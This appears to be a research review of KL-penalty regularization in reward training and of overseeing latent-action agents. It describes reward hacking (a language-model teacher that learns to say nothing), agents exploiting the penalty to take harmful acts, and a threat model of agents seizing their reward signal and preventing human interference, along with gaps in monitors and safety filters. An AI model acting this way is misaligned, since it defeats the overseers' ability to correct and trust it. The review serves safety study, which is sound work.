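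Researchers can measure human-likeness directly in board games. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022), Jacob, Wu and colleagues started with policies cloned from human games. They added search, which looks ahead to estimate the value of each move, and penalized it for choosing moves differently from the clone. In chess and Go, the resulting programs were stronger than the clones and predicted human moves better. In a version of the strategy game Diplomacy without negotiation, their program was much stronger than the clone and predicted human moves about as well.

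People look ahead too, which may be why a moderate amount of search made the predictions better. The results show that a program can earn more reward and also match people more closely if the pull toward the prior is strong enough, whereas VPT's schedule steadily weakened that pull. The programs chose moves by search during play, so the results don't show that a network stays human-like through millions of games of reward training.

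Driving is closer to VPT's case because the agents learn through practice. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained a policy to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained simulated drivers among copies of themselves, with a small penalty for departing from that policy. The drivers reached their goals 93 percent of the time and collided about 3 percent of the time, and their driving stayed similar to recorded human driving. In the earlier traffic study, agents that practiced without being trained to stay close to human data drove less realistically than an imitation policy.

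Reward training can even make an agent look more human if the clone is clumsy. In the robot-hand study by Guo and colleagues, judges mistook the best reward-trained agent for a person more often than the clone. That agent was restricted to short action sequences learned from people. This limits what reward training can change more directly than a penalty does, because the agent can reorder human movements but can't invent a new one within a sequence.

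Researchers could make a similar comparison for VPT, because Baker and colleagues released the early-game model, the agent trained from it with rewards, and recordings of paid players trying to make a diamond pickaxe. Running both networks on those recordings would show which human actions became less likely after reward training. To find actions that became more likely, researchers would also have to compare the networks' probabilities in situations the reward-trained agent reaches on its own.

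## How a reward-seeking agent can satisfy the penalty and still leave human behavior

A KL penalty keeps an agent close to the behavior prior, which is only a model of people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen et al.) argues that a reward-seeking agent can exploit this in unfamiliar situations, where the prior gives some probability to acts that no person would choose, by picking whichever of them earns the most reward. The penalty depends on the probability the prior gives the act, which may be fairly high even if a person would never do it.

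Suppose a Minecraft agent reaches a situation that no player recorded, and the prior assigns a 1 percent probability to burning down another player's house, which people would never do there. An agent that always burns the house incurs a penalty of ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats. The penalty averages less than 0.0004 nats per frame over the 12,000 frames of a ten-minute game.

The agent incurs this penalty only once because the prior's predictions depend on the agent's past actions, which are evidence of who is playing, as in the example of the builders and miners. Once the fire is burning, the prior gives a high probability to whatever an arsonist would do next. If it gave each later action a probability of only 1 percent, the total penalty would be about 55,000 nats. VPT's short memory doesn't prevent this, because the burning house is visible on the screen.

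An agent can be close to the prior and still far from people, even when people are also close to the prior. In this example, D(people‖prior) is −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01, and D(agent‖prior) is zero for an agent that acts exactly like the prior. Yet D(agent‖people) is infinite, because the agent burns the house one time in a hundred and people never do. Two towns within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart, but the KL divergence has no such rule.

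These figures use the standard order of the penalty. VPT's reversed order would make very rare acts even cheaper.

### The little-constraint theorem

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an ideal imitator, ξ, that predicts people's actions using Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that no real computer can carry out exactly. It assigns every computer program that could predict those actions a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

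Let U be a reward function that scores whole histories between 0 and 1, and let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Choose any target v below the highest average reward available from this point on, as the imitator predicts it. Then some policy π earns more than v and satisfies

D(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v ξ(h))] × ln 2.

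Here h is the history so far, ξ(h) is the probability the imitator gave to it, and d is a small constant. The divergence covers all the agent's remaining actions. (The paper prints a division by ln 2 where its proof supports a multiplication. The printed limit is looser but also true.)

The proof starts from any program that describes how people act. A slightly longer program behaves identically until E happens and then pursues the reward. If the addition takes Δ bits, the longer program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Both make the same predictions until E happens, so earlier data can't change this ratio. So when E happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on programs that switch to pursuing the reward. The imitator then gives any sequence of reward-seeking actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward seeker gives it, so the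 divergence can't exceed Δ ln 2, however long the agent runs.

If the switch takes 100 bits, the limit is 69 nats, or 0.006 nats per frame over ten minutes. The real number of bits is hard to estimate, especially for the last term, which is included because the search for a good policy needs that number as an input.

Cohen and colleagues assume, rather than derive from the theorem, that the high-reward policy is harmful. The assumption applies to agents that could get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal and preventing people from interfering, and that are capable enough to find such a plan. Such an agent can imitate people without using any of its KL budget until a suitable event occurs, and then use the whole budget.

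More training data hardly helps, because simple new events keep happening. A computer-use agent trained on recordings from 2026 will eventually see a desktop clock that reads 2027. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Some other measures of distance are worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. With a limit of 0.05 on that distance, an agent could burn the house 5 percent of the time even if the prior were a perfect copy of people. A finite KL divergence from such a prior would rule this out.

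### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. Mixtral played a student, and the agent, which started from the same model, played the teacher. The reward was a second model's rating of how positive the student's replies were. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the design of the agent's network limited its total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The researchers had first tried an ordinary penalty on each token, but a weak penalty no longer restrained the agent once it found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one prevented it from learning at all.

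The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. The agents used most of their budget in the first few turns. After that, silence used little of the budget because Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies.

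GPT-3.5, as judge, rated the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 85 percent of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent. When conversations were twice as long but the budget was unchanged, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence instead of the average per token.

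An agent with a budget of 10 nats can do in every conversation something that the model does in only about one in 22,000 (e^10). The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is talking. If they are right, the agents' behavior was further from human behavior than from the model's, but this is a judgment about the training data, not a measurement.

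The experiment shows that a reward-seeking agent can push a real predictive model into simple, unhelpful behavior while incurring only a small penalty. It doesn't test the theorem's claim about unprecedented events, and Cohen and colleagues say it doesn't confirm that high-reward policies are simple in general. It also used text, not video, but a cloned game policy may have a similar weakness. Early versions of VPT's policy often stood still more than 95 percent of the time, so an agent rewarded for avoiding damage could probably stand still and incur very little penalty.

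### When the reward is only approximately right

In the teacher experiment, the reward was a poor measure of good teaching. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this problem systematically. A large reward model stood in for human judges, and smaller reward models learned to predict its preferences. As a language model trained on a small model's scores, its answers at first improved by the large model's standard and then got worse. The large model's score followed

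R = d (α − β ln d), where d = √D(agent‖original).

The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and training past that point is called overoptimization.

A KL penalty didn't raise the large model's score at any distance. It only made training settle earlier on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. A penalty therefore helps if it stops the agent before the peak, but developers can't locate the peak without some measure of what they want.

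Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the useful distance depends on M, the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. Their theory treats the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. It predicts that the gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of ln M or the KL budget, whichever is smaller, and this prediction fit their language-model experiments well. With 300,000 comparisons, ln M is 12.6 nats, and ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3. VPT's hand-written reward uses no human comparisons, but the result would matter to developers who train a reward model on people's judgments of gameplay.

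### Small changes that lead to different places

In games and other tasks with many steps, an agent can also drift away from human behavior gradually. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin pump whose reward overweights the cost of insulin. At each step, the agent gives slightly less insulin than the original policy would. Each action looks normal, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

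One study compared a penalty on the agent's actions with a penalty on how often it takes each action in each situation. In the insulin task, the original policy's true score was −72.6 thousand. The best agent with a KL penalty on actions scored −73.4 thousand, and the best with a KL penalty on situations and actions scored −48.9 thousand. Penalizing actions also brought no clear improvement in a pandemic simulation, but it did help in a traffic simulation and with a language model.

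Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, the average of π(a)/π₀(a) − 1 over the agent's actions. The penalty for always burning the house would then be 99 instead of 4.6, and for always taking an act with a prior probability of one in a million, it would be 999,999 instead of 13.8. Their method takes the square root of the divergence, which still penalizes rare acts much more than KL does. But the chi-squared divergence also measures distance from the prior, so it can't correct a prior that gives too much probability to acts people never take.

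### Rare acts with enormous rewards

An agent can also collect a large reward by taking an extreme action very rarely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can make the KL penalty almost useless if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger.

Suppose actions drawn from the prior have a reward error above t with probability 1/t². An agent that raises the probability of errors above 1,000 to 1 percent gains at least about 10 units of reward on average and incurs a penalty of 0.08 nats. Raising the probability of errors above 1,000,000 to 0.001 percent also gains at least about 10 units, but the penalty is only 0.00015 nats. If the tail were light, with probability e^(−t), the penalty would be about 10 nats in either case.

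Such an agent would behave like the prior in all but one game in 100,000, so human judges would almost never notice a difference. It would also be no more useful than the prior, because all of its extra reward would come from errors.

Kwa and colleagues prove that reward training with a small enough KL penalty produces good results when the errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of what the developer wants. The two language reward models they tested looked light-tailed. In one of them, using the best input from a deliberate search 1 percent of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and gained only 0.026 units of reward. But they think the errors are probably not independent in practice, which may explain why Gao and colleagues still saw overoptimization.

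VPT's reward probably doesn't have this problem, because most items stop earning reward after a set quantity and a ten-minute game leaves little time to collect diamonds. The risk is greater for a computer-use agent that trades stocks for profit, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. Capping its reward would limit the problem, but the agent would then have no reason to avoid very large losses.

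### Quantilizers

A limit on each act works better against rare extremes than a limit on the average. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces a proposal of this kind by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute. Her quantilizer ranks the acts a person might take by their reward and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. As Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, explains, no act becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

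π(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q.

If people's actions cause an average harm of k that the reward leaves out, the quantilizer's actions cause at most k/q of such harm on average, provided the reward never leaves out benefits.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, nats from the prior, the same figure as for the house-burning agent. But suppose an act has a prior probability of one in a billion. An ordinary agent limited to 4.6 nats could take it about a quarter of the time, while the quantilizer would take it at most once in ten million times.

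This protection also depends on the prior's accuracy. If burning the house has the highest reward and the prior gives it 1 percent, a quantilizer burns the house every time with q = 0.01 and one time in ten with q = 0.1.

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks by cloning only the highest-scoring recordings of people. In one task, Video Pinball, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained only for reward exploited flaws like this in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than they did by the true measure. However, the only quantilizer that clearly beat plain imitation was one that cloned the top 1 percent of recordings in a task with a simulated hopping robot. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Too little data may be part of the reason, since Video Pinball had 380 recorded games and the best tenth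 is only 38.

### How strong the objections are

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are not ideal Bayesian predictors. The claim that more data barely helps depends on that ideal, but the house-burning example requires only a prior that makes the harmful act much more likely than it is for people. Experiments would be needed to find out how often a policy cloned from video does this in unfamiliar situations, since neither the theorem nor the Mixtral experiment shows it.

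Ordinary reward training also can't reinforce an act until the agent has tried it. VPT's agent played about 1.4 million games. If each game gave it one chance to burn a house, a starting probability of 1 percent would lead to about 14,000 burnings, while a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly lead to none. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum discussion, suggests that current training methods favor strategies the model has already used successfully. An agent that plans ahead doesn't have this limit, because it can evaluate an act without trying it.

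Developers could also set a very small budget. With a total of 0.1 nats, the agent could raise the probability of burning the house only from 1 percent to about 8 percent. But a budget that small would also prevent it from learning much. Suppose a prior makes an iron pickaxe in one game out of 1,000. VPT's best agent made one in over 80 percent of games, and a change that large takes at least

0.8 ln(0.8/0.001) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.999) = 5.0 nats.

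That is more than the penalty for always burning the house. A limit on the total allows a harmful change whenever it allows a useful one of the same size.

Resetting the reference policy during training also weakens the limit. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026), making the current agent the new reference at each of k stages leads to the same best policy as one stage with a penalty k times weaker. In that paper's experiments, however, resets gave a higher true reward than a single stage, so weakening the limit doesn't always make the result worse.

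Another response is to correct the reward whenever the agent exploits it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that developers can usually fix a particular failure once they know about it, but argue that a capable agent has too many possible failures to list in advance. In their example, an agent managing a power grid is rewarded for preventing outages. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces the number of outages but risks a much larger one. In their main theorem, they prove that a safe reward may need an impractical amount of information about what people want. They assume that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about others, or that values carry over only within fixed groups of outcomes, so better generalization could reduce the amount needed.

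Marklund and colleagues also prove that optimizing a harmless policy by a limited amount can improve it, even with little information about what people want. This supports using a penalty, but the proof shows only that a suitable reward and penalty weight exist, not how to find them.

A reward can also be lowered to account for uncertainty about it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the estimated reward with −β ln E[e^(−r/β)], where E is the average over the reward model's distribution of possible rewards. If an act has a 99 percent chance of earning 10 and a 1 percent chance of earning −50, its average reward is 9.4. With β = 10, the formula gives −6.1, so the agent would avoid the act. This helps only if the reward model assigns some probability to its estimate being wrong.

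In a discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one commenter questioned whether imitation is any worse than reward in new situations, since both require extrapolating from the past. Another replied that people can often recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when it involves steps they would never have taken. That is a reason to use reward training, but it also means a penalty for unfamiliar steps would block some useful ones.

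A third commenter proposed penalties at several scales, so that both the individual tokens and a summary of the whole text would have to look normal. This might address a problem described in the other forum discussion, that a penalty may keep sentences natural without constraining the plan behind them. A game agent could likewise use ordinary mouse movements to carry out a plan that no human player would have. A penalty on summaries of whole games might catch this, but it would require a reliable model of summaries of human games.

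### A pessimistic reference policy

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to change the reference policy. They replace the ordinary prior with the help-seeking imitator's cautious probabilities. These never exceed people's own if the true model is among the imitator's leading models, so

D(agent‖reference) ≥ D(agent‖people).

Any limit on the first divergence then also applies to the second. Suppose the ordinary prior assigned a 1 percent probability to burning the house because one model in a hundred predicted it with certainty and the others ruled it out. The cautious probability is the lowest that any of these models assigns, which is zero, so an agent that ever burned the house would receive an infinite penalty. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do."

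When the models disagree, an agent that always acts for itself incurs a penalty even if it follows this reference as closely as possible. In the earlier example of the half-cut trunk, the cautious probabilities added up to only 0.91, so the smallest penalty such an agent could incur at that step is −ln 0.91 = 0.094 nats. If the models disagreed this much in every frame, the minimum penalty for a ten-minute game would be about 1,130 nats. The agent would have to leave many decisions to a person, or its developer would have to allow a budget so large that it no longer gave useful protection.

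The cautious reference could also block useful skills. If one leading model wrongly predicts that players never smelt iron, the agent can't smelt iron without help.

Cohen and colleagues have no practical version of this reference to test. Developers could train several networks and use the lowest probability any of them gives, but networks trained on the same videos may all make the same mistake. The researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the important possibilities. For video, the networks would also have to model the actions people actually took. If they all learn from the same faulty labels, they can all predict an action that no one in the videos performed.

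## Inspecting and constraining agents that act through learned codes

A KL penalty shapes what an agent learns. Once the agent is running, an overseer (a person or a program) can also check what it is about to do.

Suppose a robot with a latent-action policy has to put a cup on a shelf. The policy receives the camera image and the instruction, and outputs code 5. A decoder turns code 5 into a command, such as "move the gripper 2 centimeters left and 1 down," and the motors carry it out.

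| Point | What an overseer can read | What an overseer can block |
|---|---|---|
| Image and instruction | The scene and the request | A forbidden request, or any work while a person is within reach |
| Latent action | A code with no agreed meaning | Particular codes, if someone has worked out what they do |
| Decoded command | Direction, speed, gripper position | Any command over a limit |
| Motors and sensors | The real movement and force | Only the rest of a movement that has already begun |

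VPT's policy outputs keys with known names, so the second row doesn't apply to it. In the list that Baker and colleagues published, Q drops an item and the left mouse button attacks. A developer who doesn't want the agent to drop things can remove Q. Baker and colleagues did something similar when they stopped the agent from typing arbitrary letters. The agent can still type W, A, S, D, E and Q when the recipe search box is selected, because those keys also control the game, but Baker and colleagues never saw an agent do this. A named key can also have more than one effect, so an overseer has to know the situation as well as the key. Inside a menu, for example, the left mouse button picks up items instead of attacking.

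Some latent-action systems, including LAPA, no longer produce codes when they act, so there are none to inspect. Ye and colleagues tried keeping LAPA's code layer and adding a decoder, but the robot performed worse.

Alvarez, Caballero and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision*, use one policy that outputs codes for two robots, each with its own decoder. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EgoLAM*, also use a policy that outputs codes, but they fine-tune it together with its decoder on robot commands. This can change what the codes stand for, so a dictionary of codes made before fine-tuning may be wrong afterward. Ding, Wang and colleagues also tried freezing the policy and training only the decoder, which avoids the problem.

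### How many options there are to check

VPT's main list of 8,641 entries carries about 13 bits per step, compared with 3 for a list of eight codes. With the separate choice among 121 mouse movements, the policy has about 527,000 options, or 19 bits. An overseer could preview all eight codes before each step, but not half a million combinations. However, the combinations are made of named parts, so a single rule against pressing Q removes half of them. LAPA's 4,096 codes also have parts, but nothing guarantees that a part means the same thing in every code.

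Continuous codes have no list to audit. An overseer can test some codes and hope that those in between behave similarly.

Even a short list of codes can be misleading. In *LARY*, a benchmark for latent actions, Nie, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one model with a list of 64 codes, but it used only one of them (1.6 percent). Yet a classifier could recognize 69 percent of human actions from the numbers that the model computes before it picks a code, compared with 70 percent for a similar model that used all 64 codes. An overseer who logged only the first model's codes would have seen the same one at every step.

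### Rendering a code as a picture

The forward model can generate an image of a code's expected effect. Ye and colleagues gave their model a picture of a block-pushing robot and each of eight codes in turn, and each code produced a distinct movement. Code 0, for example, moved the arm slightly left and forward. With codes learned from human videos, some images showed the camera moving instead of a hand.

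An overseer could also preview several steps. Ye and colleagues gave a policy that had not yet learned any robot commands the instruction to take broccoli out of a pot, then rendered the codes it chose as images. In the images, the arm reached into the pot and moved down to grab the broccoli, but the broccoli disappeared as the arm moved away. These images would show an overseer what the policy was attempting but not where the broccoli would end up.

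These pictures are predictions, and as the frame-swap test showed, a code can carry part of the next frame's appearance as well as a movement. A picture also shows what the code represented in the videos, but the robot's decoder may turn the same code into a different movement. An overseer could simulate the decoded command, compare the result with the picture, and stop the robot if the two differ. No published work seems to have tested this check.

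### Whether a code keeps its meaning

A dictionary of codes is useful only if each code means the same thing everywhere. If Lachapelle's conditions for this don't hold, both the decoder and the overseer may need the current frame to interpret a code.

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Olaf-World*, explain why this happens. Ordinary training compares each prediction only with the clip it came from, so nothing makes the code for "walk forward" the same in two different scenes. They trained a simple classifier to recognize eight walking and looking actions from the codes for first-person video, then tested it on third-person video. For AdaWorld, an existing model, the average F1 score fell from 0.60 to 0.48. Their own method links codes to the overall change in a pretrained video network's features. Its score was higher but also fell, from 0.81 to 0.63.

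*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) tests whether codes keep their meaning when transferred between videos. It applies the codes from one video to another, infers new codes from the generated video, and uses those to predict the original. If the codes kept their meaning, the prediction would be as good as one made with the original codes. The error rose by 3 to 7 percent for discrete codes and by 13 to 34 percent for continuous ones, but the discrete codes started with larger errors. On one set of videos, the larger discrete code had an error of 0.29 after the two transfers, compared with 0.26 for a continuous code. Discrete codes may transfer well partly because they record less detail.

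The researchers also applied the code from a video of a walking man to a video of two people. Only the person closest to where the man had been began to move. This code therefore depends on position in the picture, and in another scene it could move whatever is there. Similarly, the codes in *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (2026) describe which way a robot's gripper moves across the image. If someone moves the camera to the other side of the table, "left" in the image becomes the opposite direction in the room.

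Some of the evidence that codes are consistent comes from selected examples. Xiang and colleagues show groups of clips from different scenes that have similar codes and similar hand movements. In *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026), codes from one video reproduce the same motion with a new actor and setting. But the researchers made the new starting images by editing the old ones with an image generator, so the layouts may have been very similar.

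Tests with scores, especially those that compare different bodies, are less encouraging:

- Alvarez and colleagues had two simulated robots demonstrate three tasks each, then tested each robot on the other's tasks. With codes learned without action labels, 36.0 percent of attempts succeeded. When training also gave similar movements similar codes, success rose to 61.3 percent, compared with 69.3 percent on the robots' own tasks.
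- *WLA³* (2026) reports 21.0 percent accuracy at recognizing 12 kinds of action when a classifier trained on codes from human video is tested on robots, or the reverse. Guessing would score about 8 percent.
- *GALA* (2026) tests whether the closest code from a different kind of hand shows the same motion: grasping, holding or releasing. A competing method, METIS, was right 33.3 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. GALA's own method did better.

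### Reading the true action from a code

An overseer with some labeled recordings can train a small network, called a probe, to predict the true action from the code. Nie and colleagues did this with over a million short videos of people and robots. The probe predicted the right action from LAPA's codes 20 percent of the time. Its error in predicting robot movements was 0.97, on a scale where always guessing the average scores about 1. With features from V-JEPA 2, a general video network, accuracy was 77 percent and the error was 0.25. V-JEPA 2 had an advantage because it doesn't have to compress each change into a small code.

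Ding and colleagues retrained eight latent action models on the same collection of mostly first-person human video. A probe recognized 61 percent of human actions from the retrained LAPA's codes, compared with 15 percent in Nie and colleagues' test. The probe's accuracy therefore probably depends a lot on the videos used to train the model.

An overseer cannot enforce a speed limit by recognizing only the kind of action. With LAOM, the method from Nikulin and colleagues that uses some action labels, the probe recognized 71 percent of human actions but explained only 6 percent of the variance in how the person's wrists moved. An overseer could often tell that someone was lifting a cup but would know little about how far or in which direction the hand went. EgoLAM, which trains its code to predict measured wrist movements, raised the explained variance to 53 percent.

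Ding and colleagues also tested the codes on still scenes by slightly warping the second image, as if the camera had moved. In seven of the eight models, the typical code changed at least as much as it did for a real movement. An alarm triggered by unusual codes might therefore go off whenever someone bumps the camera.

It may be better for the policy to predict quantities people can read. In a small test on two simulated tasks, Ding and colleagues trained a policy to predict wrist movements instead of the full code. After fine-tuning, it succeeded 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 67.7 percent for the policy trained on the code. If this holds more widely, developers wouldn't have to give up performance to get a readable intermediate step. They would still need videos with measured hand movements to train the model that supplies those targets.

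### When the decoder gets a code wrong

LAPO's decoder needed fewer than 256 labeled transitions to play well on average, but that is too few to cover rare codes. If a code appears once in 1,000 steps, the chance that it is missing from 256 independent examples is

0.999^256 = 0.77.

An agent acting 20 times a second would output such a code about every 50 seconds. The decoder would still turn it into a command, based on what it had learned from other codes.

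Grasping is a rare but important action in robot demonstrations. When LAPA's robot had to pick up an object and put it in a sink, it reached the object in 83 percent of attempts, but most of its failures came from closing the gripper too early. Ye and colleagues suggest that 150 labeled demonstrations may be too few, because each contains only one or two grasps. LAPA has no separate decoder, but one trained on the same data could make the same mistake. If the policy correctly chose a code for "approach the cup" but the decoder closed the gripper too early, the log of codes would still look normal.

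The code may also lack information an overseer needs. Lee and colleagues, for example, couldn't recover the opening and closing of the gripper from LAPA's code. Force is probably even harder to recover, because resting a finger on a button looks much like pressing it. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) leaves open whether latent actions represent things an agent can do or only groups of similar-looking movements. It predicts that they will do poorly when two actions look alike but need different motor commands.

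An overseer could count how often each code appeared in the decoder's training data and slow the robot down whenever a rare one comes up. For continuous codes, it could instead measure the distance to the nearest code in that data. There seem to be no published tests of either check on latent-action agents.

### Checking the decoded command

A decoded command has known units, so a program can check it without understanding the code. *VLSA* (2025) describes a filter for robot policies that output the gripper's velocity, rotation and opening. It models the gripper and nearby obstacles as ellipsoids and uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the robot is safe. In a simple step-by-step version, h is the distance to an obstacle beyond a safety margin, and each command must satisfy

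h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now), with γ between 0 and 1.

If the gripper is 10 centimeters outside the margin and γ is 0.2, it must still be at least 8 centimeters outside after the next step. If the policy commands a 5-centimeter move toward the obstacle, the filter shortens it to 2 centimeters, the smallest change that meets this limit. The allowed step shrinks as the gripper gets closer, so the gripper never crosses the margin as long as the robot follows the commands and the program has located the obstacle correctly.

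Changing one command at a time can leave the robot stuck. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that the safe command closest to the original may keep the robot beside an obstacle instead of moving it around. It adds a preference for commands that follow a route past the obstacle. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) adjusts a whole chunk of actions together, and in its example the robot goes around a bottle and finishes the task. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies safety limits while the policy generates its movements instead of correcting them afterward.

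These filters should also work on the output of a latent-action decoder, since they need only the command and the scene. There seems to be no published test of this, or of a safety filter that acts on the codes themselves.

Researchers have also tried to change a policy's behavior by altering the network's internal activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) used this method to steer one policy in simulation and another on a real robot arm, without further training. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a fixed change to the activations made the robot move higher, as intended, but task success was low, so the researchers trained a controller to adjust the change as the robot moves.

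An overseer might edit a latent-action policy's code directly. *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* mixes the code for a still clip with the code for a full movement, and the generated video shows the arm moving part of the way. An overseer might be able to slow a robot down this way, but the evidence is from generated video, not a robot.

### Harmless steps in a harmful sequence

Limiting each step an agent takes doesn't limit the combined effect of those steps. With eight codes, there are 8^10, or about a billion, possible sequences of ten steps. "Select all," "delete" and "save" are ordinary commands, but running them in that order wipes a document. If the agent outputs named keys, a program can check for this sequence directly. If it outputs codes, the program has to wait for the decoder to translate them into keys, and may detect the danger only when the last command arrives.

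HiLAM, Kim and colleagues' method for grouping codes into longer skills, might give earlier warning because it picks a skill before it chooses the movements. A forward model can also render the codes that HiLAM predicts. But the skills are also unnamed learned codes, and a sequence can become dangerous partway through a skill. Carrying a bowl to a table and to the edge of a balcony could look like the same skill. Kim and colleagues tested whether skills help robots complete tasks, but did not test whether an overseer can use them to spot harm.
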